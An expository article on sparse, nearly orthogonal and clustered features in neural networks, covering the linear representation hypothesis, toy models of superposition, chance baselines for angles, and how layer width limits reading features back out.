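# Sparse and well-separated features in neural networks, and what they imply for generalisation

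## What it means for features to be sparse, separate or clustered

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. That list is the layer's activation vector for the input, also called its representation. The numbers encode the properties of the input that affect the network's output, such as a sentence being in French or a photograph showing a dog. A property represented in this way is a feature.

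In one influential account, an activation vector is a sum of a few features, each with its own direction, and these directions are nearly at right angles to one another. Other research, mostly on image classifiers, finds that the activation vectors for inputs of the same kind form tight clusters. Both pictures suggest a well-organised network, which might seem likely to generalise, that is, to perform well on inputs outside its training data.

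The evidence for that expectation is mixed. The two pictures contain three claims (few features are active at once, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and inputs cluster), and one can be true of a network when the others are not. "Performing well on new inputs" covers several abilities, and a structure that helps with one may not help with another. Some of the reported structure would also appear in random vectors.

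### Vectors, directions and probes

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but two are enough to show how features add. Suppose that being in French adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and being a question adds (0.6, 0.8). These two vectors are the feature directions. An English statement then gives (0, 0), a French statement (1, 0), an English question (0.6, 0.8) and a French question (1.6, 0.8).

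Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 and both lengths are 1, so the cosine is 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53°. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

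When feature directions overlap, measuring one feature can pick up another. If "French" is measured by how far a vector extends along (1, 0), an English question scores 0.6 when it should score 0. This error is called interference. It can be avoided with a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on activation vectors with known labels. The probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a learned weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. Weights of (1, −0.75) give 0 for both English inputs and 1 for both French ones, and weights of (0, 1.25) likewise separate questions from non-questions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) conclude from a similar pair of features, "cat" and "happy", that the probe for one feature has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but that those directions need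 not be perpendicular to each other. A perfect probe is therefore not evidence that the features are orthogonal.

A poor probe result is just as easy to misread. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that other researchers had trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The vectors did encode the board, but relative to the player to move rather than by colour. The survey also distinguishes whether a feature can be read from a layer from whether the network uses it, which the literature often conflates. A probe can establish the first, while the second requires changing the vector and observing the effect on the output.

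### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features are directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as an approximate sum,

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + fₙ(x)wₙ,

where h(x) is the activation vector for input x, each f is the value of one feature on that input, and each w is that feature's direction.

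It draws on two older bodies of work. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's research on sparse coding described images as combinations of a few elements from a large dictionary. Later, researchers who trained networks on text noticed that arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies. For example, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. This pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved a reported 75% of the analogies on earlier tests but fewer than 30% on a larger and more varied one.

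Image networks show the same additivity. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activation vectors resembled the third. Over ten such examples, the sum was closer to the third vector than the first two were to each other, which was the baseline. This advantage disappeared when they added raw pixels instead. Ten examples is a small sample, and whole objects side by side are probably the easiest case for addition.

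People state the hypothesis in stronger and weaker versions. The strong version, that networks represent *all* their features as directions, has known counterexamples. The weak version, that *some* features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that it doesn't cover a feature that fails the test. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim should name the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether they mean that the feature can be read from the model or that the model uses it.

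### Three claims that can come apart

The sum above does not specify how many of its terms are nonzero, what the angles between the directions are, or how the resulting points are spread out. Features are sparse if only a few of the many possible ones are active on any one input. Directions are nearly orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between any two of them is close to zero. Inputs cluster if the vectors for one kind of input are much closer to each other than to the vectors for other kinds.

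Features can be sparse without being orthogonal or forming clusters. For example, twelve features could share a plane, with directions spaced like the hour marks on a clock, and each input could activate exactly one of them at any strength between 0 and 1. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.87, so they are far from orthogonal, and the points spread along twelve spokes that meet at the centre. Features can also be orthogonal without being sparse or clustered. If three neurons each represent one feature, such as the brightness, size or tilt of a drawn shape, the directions are perpendicular. But every shape has all three properties to some degree, so the features are not sparse, and the points fill a cube evenly. Finally, clusters can form when features are neither sparse nor orthogonal. The overlapping French and question directions from the earlier example could instead represent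 any two features that are active on every input. If one kind of input has strengths near 1 and 3 and the other has strengths near 3 and 1, the vectors gather around (2.8, 2.4) and (3.6, 0.8).

Sparsity, separation and clustering are linked in real networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) states that inputs with similar patterns of active features end up near one another. A layer will therefore also show clusters if each kind of input activates its own few features at steady strength. Sparsity also makes overlap between features less harmful, because a feature that is rarely active rarely interferes with others. This is why superposition, in which a layer stores more recoverable features than it has dimensions, depends on sparsity in toy networks. But each link holds only under further conditions, so measuring one property is not enough to establish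 the others.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. This can happen without superposition, which is a popular explanation, as Shi and colleagues show with a two-neuron example. Two features are stored along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and both neurons now respond to both features. The cosine between the directions is still 0, and no information is lost, since rotating back restores the original code. There is no superposition because there are still only two features in two dimensions. The features a neuron responds to depend on the choice of axes, but rotation never changes the angle between two feature directions.

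### What chance alone produces

Near-orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Suppose two random vectors have length 1 in m dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis (the "north pole" in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026)), the cosine between them is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m entries add up to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/m and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√m. In two dimensions that is 0.71. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for mid-sized language models, it is about 0.016, which puts the vectors less than one degree from a right angle.

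By an approximation in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), over 99.7% of random pairs have an overlap within three times the typical size, which at this width means an angle between about 87° and 93°. The closest pair among many thousands will overlap more than that. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived separate distributions for the typical angle and for the extremes, and a study that reports its most overlapping pair needs the distribution for the extremes.

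Some published angles are unremarkable against this baseline. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, examined how Qwen2.5-Math, a language model specialised for mathematics, represents the numbers 1 to 9. The direction separating odd from even numbers lay at 88.8° to the direction of increasing magnitude, which they take as a sign that the model encodes parity independently. But *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar average angle, 88.7°, between random low-dimensional subspaces in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. The direction separating prime from composite numbers is more informative because it lay at 68.8° to magnitude, far outside the random range. Even so, the choice of numbers may explain much of this difference. Hu and colleagues computed these directions from differences between group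 averages. Odd and even numbers from 1 to 9 both average 5, whereas the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75. The prime direction would therefore include some magnitude even if the parity direction included none, whatever else the model does.

In the same work, Hu and colleagues shifted, rotated and scaled the arrangement of the nine numbers in one task to fit their arrangement in another, then measured the remaining mismatch. It averaged about 0.010, well below the baseline of 0.077 to 0.273 they got after shuffling the numbers' identities.

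The most direct test of the problem is *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of two earlier papers that had found concepts at right angles in language models. It reran their code on inputs that should have given different results. Joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions, came out nearly perpendicular. So did five "categories" of unrelated objects (toaster, penguin, jelly) and concepts computed from random, untrained word vectors. The measurement therefore could not have shown whether trained features are arranged orthogonally, though they may be. The critique suggests that cosines would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√m to count as evidence.

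Part of the trouble came from whitening, a rescaling of the space that the earlier papers applied before measuring angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), one of those papers, justifies this step by pointing out that a cosine depends on how lengths and angles are measured, and that no choice is obviously right for a network's activation space. Rotating the space preserves cosines, but stretching it can change them. Replacing each vector in the French example with its two probe readings changes the angle between the directions from 53° to 90° and leaves every input as readable as before. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

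*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures how strongly a language model's internal states align with a direction tied to its prior over single words, meaning their frequency regardless of context. The states align less with this direction as models grow, but the same would happen with any direction because larger models have more dimensions. To control for this, the paper changes only the direction, repeating the measurement with 200 random directions at each model size. Alignment with the real direction is well above alignment with the random ones from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but close to it at 405 billion.

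### New samples, new labels and new conditions

"Generalisation" also has several meanings, which a network trained to tell cats from dogs in daytime photographs can illustrate. The usual test uses new daytime photographs from the same collection. Transfer means using the network's activation vectors for a task with different labels, such as sorting the dogs by breed. Detecting unfamiliar inputs means recognising that a photograph of a truck shows neither a cat nor a dog. A distribution shift is a systematic difference between training inputs and later ones, such as a change from daytime to night photographs. Compositional generalisation is the correct handling of familiar concepts in a new combination, such as a cat on a lawn when every cat in the training set was indoors and every dog was outdoors.

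These abilities can conflict. A classifier that shrinks the features of each class almost to a point, a pattern known as neural collapse, makes cats and dogs very easy to separate but may erase the differences between a terrier and a spaniel.

Cross-condition generalisation performance is a measure of generalisation to new combinations that connects directly to geometry. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the score of a variable's linear readout on conditions left out of training, and calls the variable abstract if the readout still works there. An ordinary probe test holds back some samples from every condition, whereas this one holds back whole conditions.

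The French example shows how much stricter that is. Suppose a probe for French is trained only on statements, so its inputs are (0, 0) for English and (1, 0) for French. The second entry is always 0, so training gives it no weight, and the threshold settles at 0.5 on the first entry. When the probe is tested on questions, it classifies the French question, at (1.6, 0.8), correctly, but it also labels the English question as French because its first entry is 0.6. A probe trained on all four kinds of input would have made no mistakes. The probe trained on statements would also have made none if the question direction had been (0, 1). This is the most concrete reason to expect near-orthogonal features to help with new combinations. The features don't have to be exactly orthogonal; with these strengths, any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 would work. That range shrinks when many features are active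 together, because their interference adds up. Sparsity limits this interference by keeping the number of active features small.

Bernardi and colleagues compare several arrangements of conditions. If each condition sits at a random point in a large space, a linear readout can learn any grouping of the conditions, but what it learns does not generalise to other conditions. If the conditions form tight clusters, one variable is abstract but the others cannot be read out, because conditions within a cluster differ only by noise. Two variables can both be abstract if they lie along perpendicular directions, with the conditions at the corners of a square. Moderately distorting the square keeps both variables abstract and lets a linear readout learn any grouping.

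They then trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear readout from the last hidden layer could learn all of them with accuracy close to 1. Only parity and magnitude, the two splits the network had been trained to report, scored above chance on digits left out of the readout's training. High readout accuracy on held-out samples was therefore almost no guide to which variables were abstract. The network also did not need abstraction for such tasks, since its last layer already supported all 35 splits.

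The same measure has been linked to behaviour in recordings from monkeys. The animals worked under two alternating sets of rules and had to infer which was in force. Before each image appeared, the current rule set was abstract in the hippocampus and in two areas of the prefrontal cortex, although a test for clusters alone would have found it only in the hippocampus. On trials that the monkeys got wrong, the cross-condition score for the rule set was lower by 0.07 to 0.11 in all three areas, a statistically significant drop. Bernardi and colleagues stress that ordinary decoding accuracy, by contrast, showed no significant drop. However, it still fell by 0.05 to 0.07, with much wider error margins, and in two of the three areas it fell by nearly as much as the cross-condition score. The recordings therefore do not show whether abstraction tracks behaviour better than ordinary decoding accuracy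 does.

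## Toy networks that store more features than they have dimensions

A layer with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap and interfere. Researchers cannot easily check whether a language model does this, because nobody has a list of the features it represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they chose themselves.

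### The experiment

Each input is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features stand in for meaningful properties of real data, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a famous person's name in a sentence.

The network multiplies the list x by a matrix W to get a shorter list, h = Wx. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so h is exactly the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. To read the features back, the network takes the inner product of h with each direction, adds a learned constant (the bias) and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

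x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs. The importance weight Iᵢ makes errors on some features count more than errors on others. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also trained the same network without the ReLU.

In one set of runs, 20 features had to pass through five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features, at right angles to one another, and dropped the other 15. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored additional ones along overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, and eventually the most important ones did too. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

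### Why sparsity makes overlap worthwhile

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Shi and colleagues work through a version in which each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could use the whole dimension for the first feature and always output 0 for the second. It would then be off by 1 whenever the second feature was active, so its average squared error would be p.

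Alternatively, the network could store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1. Two ReLU readings then recover them separately, one from positive values and the other from negative values. This fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both readings are zero. That happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the average error is 2p². For features active on 1% of inputs, the error is 0.0002 with overlap and 0.01 without it.

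Overlap gives a lower error in this comparison whenever p is below one half. The baseline is slightly unfair, since the network could output the dropped feature's average value instead of 0. That would lower the baseline's error to p(1 − p) and the threshold to one third, but overlap would still give a lower error for rare features.

The ReLU is essential here because a linear readout of the first feature is wrong whenever the second is active alone. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that a nonlinear readout recovers almost perfectly.

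Elhage and colleagues make the same argument for larger networks by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. As sparsity rises, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss. On those inputs, the ReLU removes negative interference, so it does not add to the loss.

The change from dropping a feature to overlapping it with another is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features, training ten networks at each setting, and found sharp boundaries between ignoring the second feature, overlapping it with the first and giving it the whole dimension. Their calculation also predicts sharp boundaries, because the best arrangement switches where the losses cross, but it compares only those three arrangements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the loss exactly and found another regime, in which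 both features point the same way when they are dense and important.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a toy network with a quadratic activation instead of a ReLU. Shi and colleagues explain that whether features can share dimensions in this network depends on their kurtosis rather than their sparsity. A feature's kurtosis is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average second power. Features of intermediate importance can share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. If a feature is +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2 and otherwise 0, its kurtosis is 1/p, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active on fewer than a third of inputs.

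### Triangles, pentagons and the limits on overlap

With more dimensions, the features formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. Opposed pairs, like the +1 and −1 above, appeared over a wide range of those levels. Other features formed triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms, which are solids with eight corners. Each shape occupied its own few dimensions, at right angles to those of the other shapes, so a feature interfered only with others in the same shape.

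A network can store three features in a plane by arranging their directions in a triangle, 120° apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength t. The three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU turns them into t, 0 and 0, which is exactly right for any strength. But if all three features are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so the activation vector is the same as for an input with no active features, and no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

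When two features are active, the ReLU readout is only partly accurate. If each has strength 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the readout gives the right pair at half strength. If one is more than twice as strong as the other, the ReLU sets the weaker one's reading to zero. Both strengths can still be recovered, because every nonzero point in the plane corresponds to only one combination of at most two features, but that takes a more complicated readout than this network has.

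The triangle shows how superposition could harm compositional generalisation. A network trained on inputs where three features rarely occur together can store them in a triangle with almost no increase in training loss, and will then fail on an input that combines them. This is an inference from the geometry, and Elhage and colleagues did not test it on unseen combinations.

Elhage and colleagues tested the networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Interference makes networks more vulnerable to these, since small changes to many other features can add up to a large change in the reading of one feature. When alterations were limited to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. It also closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training on altered inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating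 it took alterations 80% as large as the input. They hesitate to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

No arrangement can avoid interference altogether once features outnumber dimensions. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of different features add up to at least

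d(d − m)/m.

The bound follows from a d × d table of all the inner products, including each direction's product with itself. The table's eigenvalues add up to d, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when m of them equal d/m, which gives d²/m. The squares of the table's entries have the same sum as the squares of its eigenvalues, so they add up to at least d²/m. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution, which is d, gives the bound.

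For a pentagon, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each direction is 72° from two of the others, with cosines of 0.31, and 144° from the other two, with cosines of −0.81. The squares of these four cosines add up to 1.5 per feature, or 7.5 in all, so a regular pentagon has the smallest possible total. Unlike a triangle, it has some positive overlap, which the ReLU doesn't remove. Training makes the bias slightly negative, which cuts off small readings, and lengthens the directions to compensate.

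At the chance level from the previous section, an average squared cosine of 1/m, d directions have a total overlap of about d(d − 1)/m. For five directions in a plane, that is 10, well above the bound of 7.5. For 400 directions in 30 dimensions, it is 5,320, and the bound is about 4,933, only 7% lower. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, even a perfect arrangement has almost as much total overlap as a random one. The toy networks differ from chance mainly in *where* the overlap falls. In an opposed pair, each feature overlaps only with its partner, and this overlap is harmless because it is negative, whereas random directions spread the overlap over every pair, with both signs.

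Feature capacity expresses this overlap as a fraction of a dimension for each feature:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of direction i and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. One in an opposed pair has 1/2, and one in a pentagon has 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. The capacities of all features together can never exceed m, so giving one feature more of a dimension leaves less for the others. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name feature dimensionality. It describes only the geometry: each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 2/3 whether or not the three ever occur together.

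The regular shapes are probably the part of these results least likely to apply to other networks. Elhage and colleagues suspect that they are "too elegant to be true" and partly specific to the toy network. The shapes depend on the features being similar. When one of the five features in a pentagon was active less often, the other four moved towards it. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two opposed pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature. The quadratic network in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* often forms one large group of features where the ReLU network forms several small ones.

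### Features that occur together

Real features, unlike those discussed so far, are not independent. A text that mentions December, for example, is more likely to mention Christmas. Elhage and colleagues switched sets of features on and off together. Where there was room, training gave the features in a set nearly perpendicular directions, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. With less room it placed them side by side, and with less still it merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to end up pointing in opposite directions.

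Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that overlap between correlated features can be an advantage. They used the same kind of network but replaced the random inputs with real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each word was a feature, so the features were still known in advance, but they occurred together as words do in ordinary writing. The training set contained about 1.6 million inputs.

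If the direction for "December" leans towards the one for "Christmas", then a text containing both words gives a stronger reading for "Christmas" than that word would produce alone. The network also needs to avoid reporting "Christmas" whenever a month appears. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" lay near the winter months. The contributions from all twelve months together almost cancelled. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, although no two of them were perpendicular. The same circle appeared in the raw word data, because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. (A later section turns to the circles that researchers have found in language models.)

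Words with related meanings also formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but Prieto and colleagues restored them at 800 by adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They explain this by the total squared length of the directions that each solution needs. Storing 10,000 features separately and filtering out the interference needs directions of length about 1, for a total of about 10,000. Exploiting correlations between features needs a total equal only to the number of dimensions, such as 200. A narrow layer or a penalty on weights therefore favours exploiting correlations.

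The two solutions also appeared in a small network with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. The features lay on a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions, formed opposed pairs when it had six to ten, and were all perpendicular when it had twelve. Real text produces a mixture of the two solutions. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

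These are clusters of feature directions, not inputs. They also show that sparse features need not be nearly orthogonal. The features are sparse because most words are absent from most texts, but training gave related words directions far from perpendicular.

The effect on generalisation depends on whether words occur together in new inputs as they did in training. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, R² was above 0.5 on texts held out of training, but close to zero when the word was the only one in the input. Context improved the reading of "Beatles" in 81% of the held-out texts that contained it. The network thus recognised the word largely from the words around it. This works on new text from the same source, where the same words occur together, but is likely to fail under a distribution shift that breaks those associations. Prieto and colleagues note that interference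 helps less when correlations differ from those in training.

### Mixed neurons in a layer with room to spare

In the earlier two-neuron example, rotating the feature directions made neurons respond to several features without any superposition. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that chance can have the same effect, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Weights are random at the start of training, so one neuron may happen to be the best match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections. The paper attributes this to causes including regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler solutions) and noise in the neurons.

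Such coincidences need not be rare. As a rough estimate, if 256 features were each assigned at random to one of 4,096 neurons, about eight pairs would share a neuron, even though there are 16 neurons per feature. Sharing does little harm if the two features rarely occur together, since one can raise the neuron's value and the other can lower it.

The details of training affect how much mixing remains. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that networks initialised with negative biases mixed features about as little as the best networks trained with an L1 penalty on the neurons' total activity, and had slightly lower loss. A penalty that was too strong hurt performance, and one that was too weak left more mixing. These results are compatible with the finding that regularisation can cause mixing, because a penalty on activity pushes each feature onto fewer neurons without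 preventing two features from landing on the same one.

### Memorised examples and learned features

The original toy networks trained on an endless supply of fresh inputs, so they had nothing to memorise. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on fixed training sets of different sizes. The inputs had 10,000 features, each zero with probability 0.999, so a typical example had about ten active features. They scaled every input to length 1 and mostly used networks with two dimensions, which they could plot. They trained each network for 50,000 updates, using the whole training set for each update.

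With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the activation vectors of the *examples* formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was storing each example as if it were a feature. With thousands of examples, this polygon disappeared and five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, while the network barely represented the rest. Neither pattern was clear between roughly 700 and 5,000 examples.

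Henighan and colleagues averaged the test loss over four training sets at each size and found that it peaked in this middle range. More data made performance worse before making it better, a pattern known as double descent. They also varied the number of dimensions and found regions where a larger network or more data increased the test loss. The results were sensitive to weight decay and the length of training.

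What the network stores changes much more clearly than how well it performs. All inputs have length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1. The peak loss in the two-dimensional networks was only about 1.01. The networks that learned features could not get far below 1, because reconstructing five out of 10,000 features perfectly removes only about 0.05% of the squared error.

Two researchers repeated parts of the work at the invitation of Henighan and colleagues. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but his networks began to learn features at about 20,000 examples, not 5,000, and his test loss rose as high as 5,000 in the middle range. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn still found double descent when he reduced both the number of features and their sparsity by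 a factor of ten, when he changed the loss, and when he added a ReLU between the layers.

Jermyn also asked what determines when a network starts to learn features. The number of times each feature appeared in the training set predicted this better than weight decay did. Networks trained at very different levels of sparsity all started to learn features once each feature had appeared about ten times, although the pattern was less clear with more dimensions. Changing the weight decay did not move the transition, which counts against the idea that it happens because weight decay eventually prevents the network from storing more examples. In another test, he repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example and four features instead of five features, so memorising and generalising can coexist in one layer. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan later returned to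 the middle regime in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, a collection of notes that the company describes as preliminary.

The networks that memorised and those that generalised differed in what their directions represented, which is easy to see only because the features were known. Neither superposition nor evenly spaced directions can distinguish the two, because both kinds of network used superposition and the memorising ones spaced their examples perfectly evenly.

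### Applying the results to trained networks

In a language model, researchers have to guess which properties of the input are features and then estimate their directions. An error at either stage can create apparent overlap or hide real overlap. Researchers also can't infer what caused an arrangement of features from its shape alone. The circle of months in the text experiment came from words that occur together, but Prieto and colleagues also describe circles in networks that perform modular arithmetic, where the inputs have no such correlations.

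Toy data can still test methods for finding features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds artificial 768-dimensional activation vectors from 16,384 known features, about 34 of which are active at a time. Some features are correlated, and others can be active only if a more general feature is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained sparse autoencoders on these vectors. These are small networks that rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a learned dictionary. None recovered the features perfectly, and one design rebuilt the vectors more accurately than the others without learning the right features. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. Success would be weaker evidence that a method works on one, because the artificial data were built from sparse features, each with its own direction.

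The same limit applies to the earlier experiments. Elhage and colleagues chose how sparse the features would be, and training produced the arrangement of directions. Their networks can show what follows if features are sparse, but not whether a language model's features are sparse, which depends on the model and its data.

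## How a layer's width limits what it can store, read and compute

Overlapping directions let a layer represent more features than it has dimensions, but the toy networks do not show how many more. A layer in a language model may have 4,096 dimensions, and there must be far more properties than that that a text could have. Whether width limits the number of features depends on what the network has to do with them. Fitting many directions into a space is easy, reading the active features back from their sum is harder, and computing new features from them is harder still.

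### Fitting directions into a space

Let m be the width of a layer, d the number of features it represents and k the number active on any one input. Suppose every entry of every feature direction is randomly +1/√m or −1/√m. The cosine between two directions is then the average of m random signs. By a standard inequality, the chance that its size exceeds μ is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). Garg and colleagues add up these chances over the roughly d²/2 pairs of directions. The total is below 1 whenever d is less than exp(mμ²/4), so some set of d directions keeps the size of every cosine at or below μ.

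A layer with 4,096 dimensions has room for at least 28,000 or so directions with all pairwise cosines below 0.1. Doubling the width raises this guaranteed number to about 780 million. Keeping the width and allowing cosines up to 0.2 raises it to about 6 × 10¹⁷. A large model is therefore unlikely to run out of directions. But when many features are active at once, their interference adds up, so the network may not be able to read them even if all the cosines are small.

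### Reading features with fixed probes

The simplest way to read features is to give each one a linear probe with fixed weights. If all feature values lie between −1 and 1, and no probe picks up more than ε/k of any other feature, then the error in each reading is at most ε when k features are active. Substituting μ = ε/k into the calculation above shows that a width on the order of k² log d is sufficient.

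Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better. A fixed linear readout that works for every combination of k features needs a width of at least the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k), unless the number of features is small for the chosen k and ε. They prove this by showing that any narrower readout misreads some combination. Their proof uses a d × d table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. The table's diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most the width m. A table of low rank with such a diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere, and so must the smaller tables for subsets of the features. There are therefore enough large entries that at least one probe responds noticeably to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features produces a false reading larger than ε. Adding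 a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't help much, because neither can reverse the order of two readings.

As with "cat" and "happy", the feature directions need not be perpendicular, and they can even be almost parallel. For example, a set of nearly perpendicular directions can serve as both features and probes. Adding one long vector to every feature direction and a different long vector to every probe changes no reading, provided the two added vectors are perpendicular to each other and to all the original directions. If the added vectors are three times as long as the original ones, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own probe. Garg and colleagues use a construction of this kind, which requires long vectors. If no feature direction or probe is longer than 1, the features have to become perpendicular as the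 permitted error shrinks to zero.

### Taking advantage of sparsity

A more elaborate decoder needs less width. Candès, Tao, Donoho and others founded compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, with results published in 2006. Their decoder picks the set of feature values with the smallest total absolute value among all sets that could have produced the activation vector. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, a width on the order of k log(d/k) is enough to recover every combination of k active features exactly. Directions can be well spread without being suitable. In the triangle example, activating all three features produces the same activation vector as activating none, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs.

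The following widths are for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out all constant factors.

| Decoder and guarantee | Formula | 20 active features | 40 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation, every combination | k log(d/k) | 216 | 405 |
| Fixed linear readout, every combination | k² log d | 5,526 | 22,105 |
| Fixed linear readout, a typical combination | k log d | 276 | 553 |

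The table omits constants, so it shows how the required width grows but not whether a particular layer is wide enough. If each active feature has strength 1, an error below 0.5 is enough to tell active features from inactive ones. With its constants included, the construction of Garg and colleagues then needs about 88,000 dimensions for 20 active features, 16 times the figure in the table.

### Typical combinations and the worst ones

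The table's last row comes from Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*. It drops the requirement that a readout succeed on every combination. Instead, it takes any one combination and asks how likely the readout is to succeed if the feature directions are random. With no noise, a width of

m = (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

keeps all d readings within ε of their true values, except with probability δ. For 20 active features out of a million, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, that is about 3,060 dimensions, which is less than many language models have.

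The requirement is so much lower because interference from a typical combination of features has mixed signs and mostly cancels. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap between two features is 0.016. Twenty such overlaps would add up to 0.31 if they all had the same sign, but with random signs they typically leave only about 0.07. The 20 features that overlap most with a given feature could still together cause a false reading of about 1.35, more than the reading of 1 that the feature itself would cause. Random inputs would almost never activate those 20 together.

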